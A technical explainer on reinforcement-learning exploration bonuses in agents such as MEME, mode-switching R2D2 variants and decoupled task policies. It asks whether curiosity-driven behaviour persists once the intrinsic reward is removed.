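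### One torso for both heads

Running Agent57's two networks takes a lot of computation, and each has to learn to interpret the screen separately. MEME has one torso (the layers that process the screen) and one recurrent memory, which both value heads share. Each head outputs a value for every combination of action and policy.

The torso and memory no longer receive the policy's position in the family, so an engineer can stop a game at any moment and see what all 16 policies would do next, given the same memory of the game so far. That would make it easy to check how often the zero-weight policy and the most curious one agree.

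The curious policies also depend on the shared memory, so it probably keeps some record of where the agent has been, which the zero-weight policy can use. That policy can also use a more detailed novelty signal than before, because at every step MEME's network receives the previous intrinsic reward and, separately, its episodic and lifelong parts.

Sharing a torso could bring back the interference that Agent57's separate networks were meant to prevent. MEME counters this partly by dividing each policy's prediction errors by their typical size, so that policies with large values don't dominate training. It averages 9.82 out of 10 on *Surround*, the game that Never Give Up's single network failed to learn, so separate networks are evidently not the only way to prevent interference. As with Agent57, though, the published scores come from policies that the bandit picks.

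### The missing cross-terms

Agent57 trains each network on its own loss. MEME trains both heads on one loss, which measures only the error in their sum. Let $G_e$ and $G_i$ be the target returns for points and novelty, and let $\delta_e = Q_e - G_e$ and $\delta_i = Q_i - G_i$ be the errors of the two heads. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{decomposed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta\delta_i)^2, \qquad L_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_e + \beta\delta_i)^2$$

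and their gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{decomposed}} = \delta_e \nabla Q_e + \beta^2 \delta_i \nabla Q_i$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{combined}} = \delta_e \nabla Q_e + \beta^2 \delta_i \nabla Q_i + \beta\delta_i \nabla Q_e + \beta\delta_e \nabla Q_i$$

The last two terms are the cross-terms, which the decomposed loss lacks. The first adjusts the extrinsic head in response to an error about novelty, and the second adjusts the intrinsic head in response to an error about points. They come from the combined loss, not the shared torso, so two completely separate networks trained on that loss would have them too.

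*Human-level Atari 200x faster* gives two reasons for the change. The agent's behavior depends on the sum, so in theory the loss should make the sum accurate. The combined loss also simplifies MEME's trust region, a rule that skips some updates when the value estimates have already moved too far from those of an older copy of the network. The paper acknowledges that under this loss the split into extrinsic and intrinsic values "no longer carries a strict semantic meaning".

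A small example shows how much meaning can be lost. Suppose an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ can take a coin worth 1 point and no novelty, or enter a side room worth no points and 20 units of novelty. Suppose also that the heads' outputs are numbers that training can adjust freely, that they all start at zero, and that training uses plain gradient descent on the combined loss. The intrinsic head's output then changes a tenth as fast as the extrinsic head's, because $\beta$ multiplies the intrinsic head's gradient.

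| | Coin | Side room |
|---|---|---|
| True extrinsic value | 1 | 0 |
| True intrinsic value | 0 | 20 |
| True sum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 2 |
| Extrinsic head after training | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Intrinsic head after training | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the heads at $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 2 |

The sums are correct, so the loss is zero and training stops. But the extrinsic head's value for the side room is 1.98, although the room contains no points. If the curiosity term were dropped and the agent acted greedily on this head, it would still enter the side room. With the decomposed loss, the heads would converge to their true values and the agent would take the coin.

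Real training is more complicated because MEME's optimizer, a variant of Adam, evens out the step sizes. This would leave the extrinsic head at roughly 0.9 for the coin and 1.8 for the side room, but the preference is the same.

A stronger objection is that the 16 policies constrain one another. If the heads had to output the same pair of values for every policy, the zero-weight policy would force the extrinsic value of the side room to be 0, and the curious policy would then force the intrinsic value to be 20. MEME has separate outputs for each policy, so the values can differ, but the policies share the hidden layers of each head, which may push the outputs toward the same pair. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* likewise says that multiplying the intrinsic head by $\beta$ retains an implicit bias toward the original split, but it does not measure how accurate either head is on its own.

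### What still holds at zero weight

For the policy with $\beta = 0$, both cross-terms vanish and the gradient is $\delta_e \nabla Q_e$. The sum contains only the extrinsic head, and its target contains only extrinsic reward. This policy's values therefore have the same meaning as in Agent57, and selecting it is still a sound way to switch off curiosity.

In Agent57, the intrinsic network trains on the bonus whatever the value of $\beta$, so it also learns how much novelty the zero-weight policy will encounter. An overseer could use that estimate to look for exploration that persists at zero weight. MEME loses this check because the corresponding output has a gradient of zero, so it isn't trained to predict novelty for this policy.

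Errors about novelty now also change the extrinsic head's hidden layers, which the zero-weight policy uses. In Agent57, any extrinsic values that carry over from a curious policy to the zero-weight policy favor the coin, 1 to 0. In the example above, they would favor the side room. More accurate training can keep this leakage small, but any that remains pushes the zero-weight policy toward curiosity.

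### All policies learn from every game

In Agent57, a stretch of play updates only the values of the policy that played it. MEME updates all 16, a method called cross-mixture training. The loss is

$$L = \eta L_{\mu} + \frac{1-\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the loss for policy $j$, $\mu$ is the policy that played, $N = 16$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The policy that played gets about 53% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 3%.

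This should help the zero-weight policy unlearn unhelpful behavior. If it always enters a side room on the way to some treasure, it can now learn from any other policy that walks past the room. It also keeps learning when the bandit rarely selects it, so a poor result at $\beta = 0$ would be harder to attribute to too little training than in Agent57.

The zero-weight policy may not unlearn short detours, however. Its discount factor is 0.9997, a horizon of about 3,300 steps, so reaching a treasure 20 steps later lowers the treasure's value by only 0.6%. When MEME learns from another policy's play, it keeps using the rewards that followed an action if that action's estimated value is within 1% of the preferred action's. It would therefore treat this detour as one the zero-weight policy might have taken. A 1% estimation error could also be enough to make the policy take the detour itself.

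### Acting from a copy of the greedy policy

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that a handful of learning updates can change an agent's greedy action in a large fraction of states. These changes make MEME's return estimates noisier, because the estimates depend on what the policy would do next.

MEME therefore learns a separate policy head by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. For each policy in the family, the head learns to give a high probability to the action that currently has the highest value:

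$$L_\pi = -\sum_{a} \mathcal{G}_\epsilon(Q)(a|x)\,\log \pi_{\text{dist}}(a|x)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_\epsilon(Q)$ is the greedy policy with slight randomness ($\epsilon = 0.0001$), and $\pi_{\text{dist}}$ is the policy head. If the greedy action switches between left and right over many updates, the head learns roughly how often each is the greedy choice. MEME skips this loss wherever the head has moved too far from an older copy of itself.

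The agent then takes the action to which the policy head gives the highest probability, apart from occasional random actions. The value heads don't affect that choice, so zeroing the intrinsic head at test time, or deleting both value heads, leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, as in the random network distillation agent. Unlike that agent, MEME has a policy head with outputs for all 16 policies, so an engineer can still switch to the outputs for $\beta = 0$.

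To drop the curiosity term from one of MEME's curious policies, an engineer would have to either bypass the policy head and act directly on the extrinsic head's values, or retrain the policy head to imitate the extrinsic head. Both options depend on the extrinsic head, whose values may partly reflect novelty.

Distillation could also turn a weak preference into a strong one. The policy head learns which action has the highest value, but not by how much, so it imitates a consistent lead of 0.001 as closely as a lead of 10. If no points are left to collect, and a trace of curiosity in the zero-weight policy's values always gives the unexplored door the highest value, the head will learn to choose that door with near certainty. If the trace is noise that changes between updates, the head should average it out.

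### Testing the changes one at a time

The paper tests these changes by removing one at a time from the full agent. It uses eight games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Surround*, and averages three training runs of a billion frames each. It measures performance by the area under the score curve, which increases with faster learning as well as a higher final score.

Replacing the combined loss with Agent57's two losses made learning less efficient in most of the games, as did removing cross-mixture training. Without the policy head, the agent learned more slowly in some games and was more likely to get stuck with a mediocre strategy in others. Removing the trust region and going back to computing targets with a slowly updated copy of the network caused the largest drop. DeepMind tuned the agent's settings on these same eight games, which may favor the full version somewhat.

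Another experiment replaces the two value heads with a single head that estimates $Q_e + \beta Q_i$ for each policy. This version performed similarly to the full agent, and the paper concludes that separate heads are no longer important. Burda and colleagues had also found no benefit from a second head when both returns were episodic.

That conclusion is about scores. None of these experiments measures how much the agent explores, and the paper gives no separate scores for $\beta = 0$. A single head has no curiosity term to drop, but MEME's two heads did not offer a reliable one either.

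### Later agents

In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) kept MEME as the base agent but replaced its exploration bonus with RECODE. RECODE keeps approximate visit counts over thousands of games instead of emptying its memory after each one. With RECODE, the agent became the first to reach the end screen of *Pitfall!*.

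They describe no change to MEME's heads or loss, so the agent presumably inherits both. But on Atari they raised the largest curiosity weight from 0.1 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, the sum is $Q_e + Q_i$, so for the most curious policy, swapping the outputs of the extrinsic and intrinsic heads would leave the loss unchanged.

More recent agents differ on whether to separate the rewards. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) combines them into one weighted training reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates both the policies and the value estimates. Its agents share a learned model of the environment, but an exploration actor and critic train on the intrinsic reward, while separate task heads use predicted task rewards for evaluation.

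Separate heads can still improve performance outside games. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains an image generator on three rewards at once, using a critic with a shared backbone. Giving each reward its own value head led to better results on all three than using a single shared head. None of the three is a curiosity bonus, but the result suggests that MEME's success with a single head may depend on its other stabilizing methods.

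## Switching between curiosity and task values within an episode

Agent57 chooses every action by adding its estimates of points and novelty. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) tested a DeepMind agent that instead alternates within a game between pursuing only novelty (explore mode) and only points (exploit mode). Keeping the agent in exploit mode switches off its curiosity. The published scores come from tests in this mode and, like the earlier agents' scores, don't measure exploration.

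### One head at a time

The agent is a version of R2D2, which Never Give Up also builds on. In the variant with an intrinsic reward, a single network processes the screen, keeps a recurrent memory and condenses the result into 256 numbers. Only then does it split into two value heads, one for points and one for the novelty bonus from random network distillation. In exploit mode the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_e$, and in explore mode the one with the highest $Q_i$. (Another variant acts at random in explore mode and has no second head.)

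Choosing from one head at a time can produce different behavior from adding the two values. Suppose an agent has three options, and $\beta = 1$:

| Option | Points value | Novelty value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the coin | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Take a scenic route to the coin | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Leave for a new room | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that adds the task and novelty values takes the scenic route. The switching agent never does, because that route is best for neither points nor novelty. If the novelty values tripled, the first agent would leave for the new room, but neither mode of the switching agent would change its choice. The switching agent's behavior depends on the share of time it spends in explore mode rather than on a curiosity weight. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this share may be easier to tune, especially when the size of the task's rewards varies.

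*SENSEI* (2025) also switches during an episode, but it does so by changing the weights within one summed reward. Its agent mostly seeks states that a foundation model rates as interesting, and gives novelty more weight once it has found one. A single exploration policy trains on this summed reward, so an engineer can't remove the novelty part by choosing a different head.

Each head of the switching agent learns the value of acting greedily on that head alone. In Agent57, $Q_e$ instead estimates the points the agent will collect if it keeps acting on the full sum, which is why dropping the curiosity term left the agent with no preferred direction in cell A of the two-cell corridor. With exact values, the switching agent's extrinsic head would assign 0.9 to moving right from A and 0.81 to moving left, even if curiosity had chosen most of the moves in training. The agent would therefore walk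 to the coin as soon as it entered exploit mode.

To learn such values from curious play, the program has to correct for the difference in behavior. Its updates look up to five steps ahead. Suppose the agent steps right from A in explore mode, turns back at B, wanders, and is in A again after five steps. Without a correction, the extrinsic target for that first step would be $0.9^5 \times 0.9 \approx 0.53$. The correction stops the lookahead at the first action that does not have the head's highest value, here turning back at B, so the target is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The program applies this rule to each head separately because the best action for novelty is often not the best for points.

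Pîslar and colleagues expected the correction to be important, but in a follow-up experiment the agent scored the same or slightly better without it. This may be because the actual discount factor is 0.997 for both heads, so five wasted steps lower a value by only about 1.5%.

### When to switch

Some of the switching rules are blind, meaning that they ignore what is happening in the game. The agent might start exploring after every 100 steps of exploit mode, or with a probability of 1% at each step. Informed rules use a signal from the agent itself. The main one is the "value promise discrepancy", the gap between an earlier forecast and what followed. Leaving out discounting, it is

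$$D = \left| V(s_{t-k}) - (R_{t-k+1} + \dots + R_t) - V(s_t) \right|$$

where $V$ is the agent's value estimate and $R$ the reward. If the agent expected 10 points $k$ steps ago, has since scored 2 and now expects 5 more, the discrepancy is 3. A large discrepancy suggests that the agent is in a part of the game it can't yet predict well, where exploring may pay off.

A discrepancy of 3 may be large in one game and tiny in another, so no fixed threshold would suit them all. The program therefore uses a mechanism called homeostasis, which keeps the average rate of switching near a target $\rho$. It standardizes the signal using its recent mean and variance, exponentiates it to get a positive number $x^+$, and starts exploring with probability

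$$\min\left(1,\ \rho\,\frac{x^+}{\overline{x^+}}\right)$$

where $\overline{x^+}$ is the recent average. With a target of 0.01, an $x^+$ five times the average gives a 5% chance of switching.

The share of time an agent spends exploring depends on both the switching rate and the length of each exploring period. If the agent starts exploring after 100 steps of exploit mode on average, and each exploring period lasts 10 steps, it explores for about 9% of the game. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) compares an agent with mice in a maze and similarly notes that the share of the agent's actions that are reward-driven also depends on how long it takes to reach the reward.

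A bandit tunes the remaining settings, much as in Agent57. Before each game it picks a target rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, and in some variants it also picks the length of the exploratory periods. Its reward is again the game score, so it can reduce exploration during training if exploring lowers the score too much.

Later agents have kept or extended these rules. *A Non-Monolithic Policy Approach of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes using the same trigger and homeostasis to choose between separate agents for exploring and exploiting. In *Learning When to Switch* (2025), the agent adjusts when it switches during the episode instead of between episodes, and performance improved by 23% in small mazes and 55% in medium ones.

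### Seven Atari games

Pîslar and colleagues ran their experiments on *Frostbite*, *Gravitar*, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Phoenix* and *Star Gunner*, with three training runs per game of about 2 billion frames each. An evaluator played from the start of each game in exploit mode only, with no random actions. They plotted its scores as curves and gave no table of exact figures.

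The main switching agent explored in bursts of 10 steps, using the informed trigger. Across the seven games, it outperformed agents that always explored, always exploited, or chose one mode for each whole game. It also beat an agent that trained on the sum of the two rewards, as the random network distillation agent does. This is the most direct comparison between switching between the two rewards and adding them, but it may not be entirely fair. If the evaluator used the summed values to choose that agent's actions, curiosity still influenced its behavior during the test.

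In every game, at least one switching variant clearly improved performance, but not always the same one. With around ten variants and three runs of each, the best variant's result in any one game is probably partly due to luck.

The proportion of time spent exploring did not by itself predict the score. High scores usually required exploring for far less than half the time, but the best results in *Montezuma's Revenge* came from a variant that used the same rule to enter and leave explore mode, which kept the proportion high. Long periods of exploring seemed to help more when the agent sought novelty than when it acted at random.

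The timing of exploration also mattered. In one comparison on *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*, agents spent 10% of their time exploring, in periods of 10 steps. Agents with an informed trigger explored heavily in some parts of the game and rarely in others, and they outscored agents that explored at regular intervals.

Agents that switch can also suffer from a lack of practice at scoring, which may have lowered Never Give Up's scores at zero weight. In *LESSON*, Kim, Kim and Sung (2023) gave their agent separate value functions for points and novelty, along with two kinds of random exploration. A learned controller chose which of the four would act, and it generally relied more on the points policy as training went on. When they removed that policy from the controller's options, so that the agent only explored, the points policy failed to learn.

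### Starting in explore or exploit mode

Pîslar and colleagues also compared agents with blind timers that differed only in the mode in which each training episode began. Starting in explore mode consistently raised the final score in some games and lowered it in others. The evaluator never explored, so the starting mode could affect its score only through what the network had learned.

Agents usually know the opening of a game well, so exploiting first can take them somewhere less familiar before they start to explore. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026), the agent follows this order in every episode, travelling to a subgoal and then switching to a novelty-driven policy. Exploring first may be better when early choices determine what is possible later, as in the strategy game *StarCraft*.

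The opening mode also affected which period lengths the bandit chose. When games began in exploit mode, it often chose long periods, up to 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes of play at four frames per step. When games began in explore mode, it tended to choose shorter ones. Both modes lasted equally long in these agents, so a long period meant the game opened with a long run of either scoring or exploring, depending on which mode came first. The bandit selects for points, which favored keeping curiosity out of the opening of the game.

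### Where exploit mode begins

During training, the agent often starts exploit mode from wherever exploration left it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, it might reach a distant room in explore mode, then switch to exploit mode and collect a jewel there. It scores the points in exploit mode, but might never have reached the room using that mode alone. Pîslar and colleagues point out that alternating can take the agent to places it would not reach from the start of the game using either mode alone. Scores from exploit periods therefore depend on both the task head's policy and the starting points reached through curiosity.

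In *Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 blog post on ten Atari games, Anderson and Bittner measured how rewards divide between explore and exploit modes. They credited each reward according to the share of exploit actions in the previous 10 steps. Agents that explored in concentrated periods earned about 95% of their points in exploit mode, compared with about 90% for agents that scattered their exploratory actions. Exploration made up about 10% of actions, so agents would earn roughly 90% of their points in exploit mode if rewards were spread evenly across actions. But a 10-step window misses any exploration that happened 50 steps before the reward it led to.

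Just after a switch, an observer could also easily mistake poorly informed choices for leftover curiosity. Anderson and Bittner found that agents chose more varied actions immediately after a concentrated period of exploration than after a scattered exploratory action. They attribute this to exploration having taken the agents to places where they had learned little.

How competent a policy appears can depend heavily on its starting state. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had agents take over simulated robots in the middle of other agents' successful runs. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached, compared with 3.9% in ordinary tests. With a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, they failed only 3.5% of the time.

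A baseline agent trained without curiosity might flounder in the same way if an experimenter placed it in a room that only curious agents reach. Starting the baseline at the beginning of the game and the curious agent in the distant room would also be unfair. A fairer comparison would start both agents from the same states, including some that each had reached by itself.

The switching agent's published scores avoid part of this problem because the evaluator always starts at the beginning of the game, with no explore mode to carry it elsewhere, and its recurrent memory contains no exploration from that game. If an engineer turned off explore mode halfway through a game, neither condition would hold, and the agent might behave oddly at first even if the switch had worked.

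The starting points that curiosity supplied in training still affect what the task head learns. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) describes Kakade and Langford's theoretical result that, under certain conditions, training from a more even spread of starting states improves performance from the original start. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) introduces a method that isolates this effect. Each training episode opens with pure exploration, and the main agent learns only from what happens afterwards. Exploration can then help the main agent become competent in remote states without training it on any exploratory steps.

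### A value head that never acts

The novelty head can also change the task policy without ever choosing an action. Both heads train the layers they share, so learning to predict novelty may serve as an auxiliary task, producing features that help the network predict points. In the curiosity version of the experiment, even the agent that always exploits has a novelty head that trains throughout but never chooses actions. Pîslar and colleagues give this as the reason its scores differ from those of the always-exploit agent without a novelty head. They warn that comparing the curiosity version directly with the random version may be misleading, and recommend comparing agents within one version.

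An always-exploit agent still varies its behavior during training, because, as Schaul and colleagues found, the greedy action changes in many states after a few updates. The programs that play the training games load new network weights every 400 steps, often in the middle of a game. The evaluator loads them only at the start of each game, so weight updates can't explain any wandering within a test game.

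The two always-exploit agents would be useful baselines for testing whether exploration persists. Only the one without a novelty head is strictly never-curious, because the bonus was not used in its training. If the switching agent wandered at test time and neither baseline did, the likely cause would be acting on curiosity during training. If the baseline with a novelty head also wandered, the more likely cause would be what the shared layers had learned from predicting novelty.

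## Training a second policy that never receives the bonus

Most of the agents so far have something a designer can switch, such as a weight, a value head or a mode. The alternative is to collect data with a curious policy, train a separate policy on that data using only extrinsic reward, and then discard the curious one. The remaining policy has no curiosity weight to set to zero. But it learned from data collected under the curiosity bonus, and gaps in that data can make it seem to be exploring even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

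### Two objectives, one stream of experience

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train an exploration policy on both rewards and a task policy on points:

$$\pi_{\text{explore}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_e + \beta r_i)\Big], \qquad \pi_{\text{task}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_e\Big]$$

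Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of what the exploration policy did, without the intrinsic rewards. The exploration policy takes all the actions during training, and the task policy takes over at test time. Unlike Never Give Up's zero-weight policy, the task policy has its own network.

Schäfer and colleagues wanted an agent that depends less on the size of the curiosity weight and on how fast the bonus fades. They tested it in two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent drops one row of a square grid at every step and chooses left or right. Each step right carries a small penalty, and the goal, worth 1, is in the bottom right corner, so a single step left puts it out of reach. Behavior that explores well in DeepSea mostly also scores well. In Hallway, the agent walks along a corridor to a goal, sometimes with empty cells beyond it. It earns 1 for first reaching the goal and 1 more for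 every ten steps it stays there, but curiosity gives it a reason to leave.

In a 10-by-10 DeepSea, two of the three decoupled agents came close to the best possible return at almost every curiosity weight from 0.01 to 100. Agents trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus were more sensitive to the weight, particularly when it was large. Hallway was harder for both kinds of agent, and neither learned much at very small or very large weights. One would expect this if the task policy is limited by its data, since an explorer that rarely stays at the goal collects few examples of the reward for staying.

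The table compares agents that use the same actor-critic method and a count-based bonus. Each figure is an average over 100 tests spread throughout training, so slow learning also lowers it. For Hallway, the two numbers are the distance to the goal and the number of empty cells behind the goal.

| Task | Trained on the sum | Separate task policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 by 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
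| DeepSea, 20 by 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, 20 and 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, 20 and 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, 30 and 0 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, 30 and 30 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

Training a separate policy hurt in DeepSea and helped in most of the longer hallways, which fits the idea that it is useful when curiosity and the task conflict. But I would not rely on this pattern much. With a bonus for prediction error instead of counts, the agent trained on the sum averaged 1.16 in the hallway with a goal 30 cells away and nothing behind it, while the separate policy averaged only 0.52.

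### Learning from moves it would not make

The task policy learns from another policy's choices, so the training program has to correct for the difference. For each recorded action, it multiplies the update by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a|s)}.$$

If the exploration policy stays at the goal 1% of the time and the task policy would stay 90% of the time, each record of staying is weighted by the ratio of the two, which is 90. A few of these rare records can then dominate training. In the 14-by-14 DeepSea, Schäfer and colleagues found that some drops in the task policy's return coincided with unstable ratios, and that clipping the ratios gave similar results.

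The problem grows as the exploration policy gives more weight to novelty. Training it on novelty alone made the two policies diverge further. The task policy still solved DeepSea, even though the exploration policy never scored well there. In Hallway, the task policy's performance appeared to suffer.

Penalizing the two policies for differing made returns steadier. Schäfer and colleagues tried applying this penalty to each policy alone and to both. The choice matters to a designer who wants to remove curiosity, because a penalty on the task policy rewards it for imitating curious behavior, even though it never receives the bonus. Applying the penalty only to the explorer keeps the task policy's objective free of curiosity.

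Even without that penalty, a task policy can learn odd behavior. In Hallway, most of the agents trained on the sum, and some of the decoupled ones, reached the goal and then stepped back and forth between it and the neighboring cell. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the agents rarely discovered the benefit of staying put, because each step of staying gives a small negative reward before the positive reward arrives, though an observer might see the behavior as leftover curiosity.

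*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods* (Rezan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, isolates this effect better. It replaces the neural networks with two tables of action values, one of which, the task table, never receives the bonus. The tables share no weights, so interference between the two objectives can't explain what the task table learned.

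In Rezan's Hallway, each step spent staying at the goal gives a reward of 1. When the explorer sought both reward and novelty, the agent got stuck in a loop of staying for one step, moving left and coming back, which earned a reward only once every three steps. The explorer had found that arriving and staying once was good, so it kept repeating that and never tried staying for a second step. An explorer that sought only novelty did try it, and its task table learned to stay.

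In DeepSea the ranking reversed. The explorer that sought only novelty might reach the goal once and then go elsewhere, and its task table failed on grids larger than 24 by 24. When the explorer sought both novelty and task reward, the task table still learned the best route at 30 by 30. No single mixture of the two rewards seems best for the explorer, even when the task policy's objective stays the same.

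Rezan also tested mazes that change partway through training. When a shortcut opened, the agent with a single table found it, but its test performance dipped first because the growing bonus had distorted its values. Agents with separate task tables switched to the shortcut without a dip. When the old route closed and only a longer one remained, the agents with separate tables were slower than the single-table agent to give up the old route. They kept heading for the blocked passage because their values were out of date, not because they were exploring.

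### Retraining after exploration ends

In *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train a new policy from scratch on all the data the exploration policy recorded, once exploration has finished, using only the extrinsic reward. They call this offline retraining, where "offline" means that the new policy learns from a fixed record and never acts during training.

Letting the bonus fade does not reliably remove the need for a second policy. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state, reaches zero only after infinitely many visits, and practical bonuses may not even shrink. In a version of AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a large maze, the average bonus from random network distillation rose during training. It also did not fall to zero in a task where a robot hand moves a ball. An agent that still trains on the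 sum of task reward and bonus is then still giving up task reward for novelty when training stops.

A small example in the paper shows what retraining can recover. An agent has to reach an apple on the far side of a wall. Its initial data contains only a long route over the top, but the best route goes underneath. Without a bonus, the agent keeps taking the long route. With a large count bonus, it explores widely and sometimes reaches the apple from below, but the policy that maximizes the mixed reward doesn't head for the apple. The retrained policy finds the best route even though no recorded trip follows it from start to finish, because value learning can join good stretches of different trips.

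On six standard robot tasks, the full method raised the average score of implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common offline algorithm, from 66.7 to 84.3. This gain reflects both the bonus and the retraining, since plain IQL had neither. Two running tasks with sparse rewards allow a closer comparison, because both methods used the bonus. With a four-legged robot, the exploration policy reached the goal 18% of the time and the retrained policy 48%. With a two-legged robot, the rates were 37% and 98%. Unlike the exploration policy's training, the retraining also sampled rewarded steps more often.

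Retraining needs a pessimistic algorithm, one that avoids giving high values to actions with little support in the data. An ordinary algorithm may overestimate an action that is missing from the data, and because the policy doesn't act in the environment during retraining, it gets no new experience to correct the error. When Mark and colleagues retrained with TD3, a standard algorithm that lacks this protection, its value estimates exploded and it learned nothing useful from the same data.

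Pessimism has a side effect that matters for persistence. IQL trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a higher estimated extrinsic value. Where the task clearly favors one action, the policy learns that action. Where it barely matters, the policy mostly copies the explorer. Suppose the explorer entered a side room 80% of the time and walked past 20% of the time, and entering lowers the expected return by 0.01. If an action with advantage $A$ gets weight $e^{10A}$, the retrained policy still enters 78% of the time:

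$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-0.1}}{0.8\,e^{-0.1} + 0.2} \approx 0.78$$

If the policy always takes its most likely action at test time, it makes the detour every time, as though it had been trained with the novelty bonus. The experiments report only returns, and such a detour would barely lower them.

### The frozen-bonus control

Retraining removes the bonus, but it also gives the network fresh weights. Fresh weights can help by themselves, because networks that train on a growing dataset tend to overfit the earliest data and then learn less from the rest, a problem called primacy bias. Without another comparison, the gain from retraining might have nothing to do with curiosity.

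Mark and colleagues therefore trained another policy from scratch on the same data, with the bonus still in its reward. They kept the network that computes the bonus frozen in its current state. This policy did substantially worse than the one retrained on extrinsic reward alone. Both started with fresh weights and learned from the same data, so the difference comes from the reward.

Freezing the bonus is important because if the predictor had kept learning from the stored screens, its errors would have shrunk during retraining, and so would the bonus. The control would then have become more like training on extrinsic reward alone, so a small gap between the two policies would have meant little.

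The experiment covers three of four possible combinations:

| | Bonus left in | Bonus taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Curious policy's weights | The exploration policy | Not compared |
| Fresh weights | Frozen-bonus control | Retrained task policy |

The most informative test of persistence would be the missing combination, which starts from the curious policy's weights and continues training on the stored data with extrinsic reward alone. If that policy explored more than the one trained from fresh weights, the old weights would be the likely cause, since the data and reward would be the same. The existing control shows that a bonus in the objective lowers performance, but not how much curiosity the weights retain after the bonus is removed.

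### Limiting what curiosity may cost

As the toy map with the distracting corridor showed, the best policy for the sum need not be the best for the task. Chen and colleagues therefore add a constraint, in a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization:

$$\max_\pi J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

where $J_E$ is the expected extrinsic return and $J_{E+I}$ the expected return from both rewards. The curious policy has to earn as many points as the best possible policy. Among policies that do, the objective favors the one that collects the most novelty. So the constraint makes curiosity a tie-breaker and doesn't remove it. An agent that satisfied it perfectly would never lose points by exploring, but it would still explore wherever that was free.

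Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the method trains a task policy as a stand-in and compares the two. The curious policy trains on

$$(1+\alpha)\, r_e + \beta r_i,$$

which amounts to a curiosity weight of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. When the curious policy earns fewer points than the task policy, $\alpha$ rises and the effective weight falls. With $\beta = 0.5$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 4 lowers the effective weight from 0.5 to 0.1. In a simple navigation task, $\alpha$ fell until the agent began finding the goal and rose later, as the agent concentrated on scoring.

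The bonus can still reach the task policy. The two policies take turns playing, and each also learns from the other's games. When the task policy learns from the curious policy's games, its update rates an action by

$$\alpha r_e + \gamma V_{E+I}(s') - V_{E+I}(s),$$

where $V_{E+I}$ is the curious policy's value for points and novelty together. Over a whole episode of the task policy's own play, these values cancel except at the starting state, which no action can change. But the practical update considers one action at a time, in states that the curious policy reached, so the cancellation is incomplete. An action can get a good rating simply because it leads somewhere novel. Updates on the task policy's own games aim at extrinsic return alone, which should correct some of this. The two policies also share the layers that process the screen.

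Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, comparing agents by the probability that a run of one outscores a run of another. Random network distillation outscored plain PPO 49% of the time, so the bonus gave no overall advantage by this measure. With the constraint, the agent outscored plain PPO 65% of the time. In *James Bond*, where the bonus without the constraint lowered the score, the constrained agent matched plain PPO, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it matched random network distillation.

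Distraction may not fully explain the *James Bond* result, though. When Chen and colleagues tuned the curiosity weight for individual games, an agent with a large weight did better in *James Bond* than one with a small weight. We would expect the opposite if curiosity only distracted the agent from scoring points.

One version of Decoupled RL penalizes the curious policy for straying from the task policy. On games where the bonus helps, it averaged 1.54 relative to plain PPO, while ordinary random network distillation averaged 385 and the constrained method 436. A few games with enormous gains dominate these averages, so the difference between 385 and 436 means little, but the drop to 1.54 is hard to dismiss. It probably occurs because the penalty ties the curious policy to a task policy that has not yet scored any points.

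### Curiosity first, the task afterwards

In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) trained Atari agents on the Never Give Up bonus alone for up to 16 billion frames, then introduced the game's points as a reward. When they continued training the same network, the exploratory behavior soon disappeared. This suggests that learned exploration doesn't last long once a network trains on the task, though an agent whose curiosity weight is set to zero at test time gets no such training.

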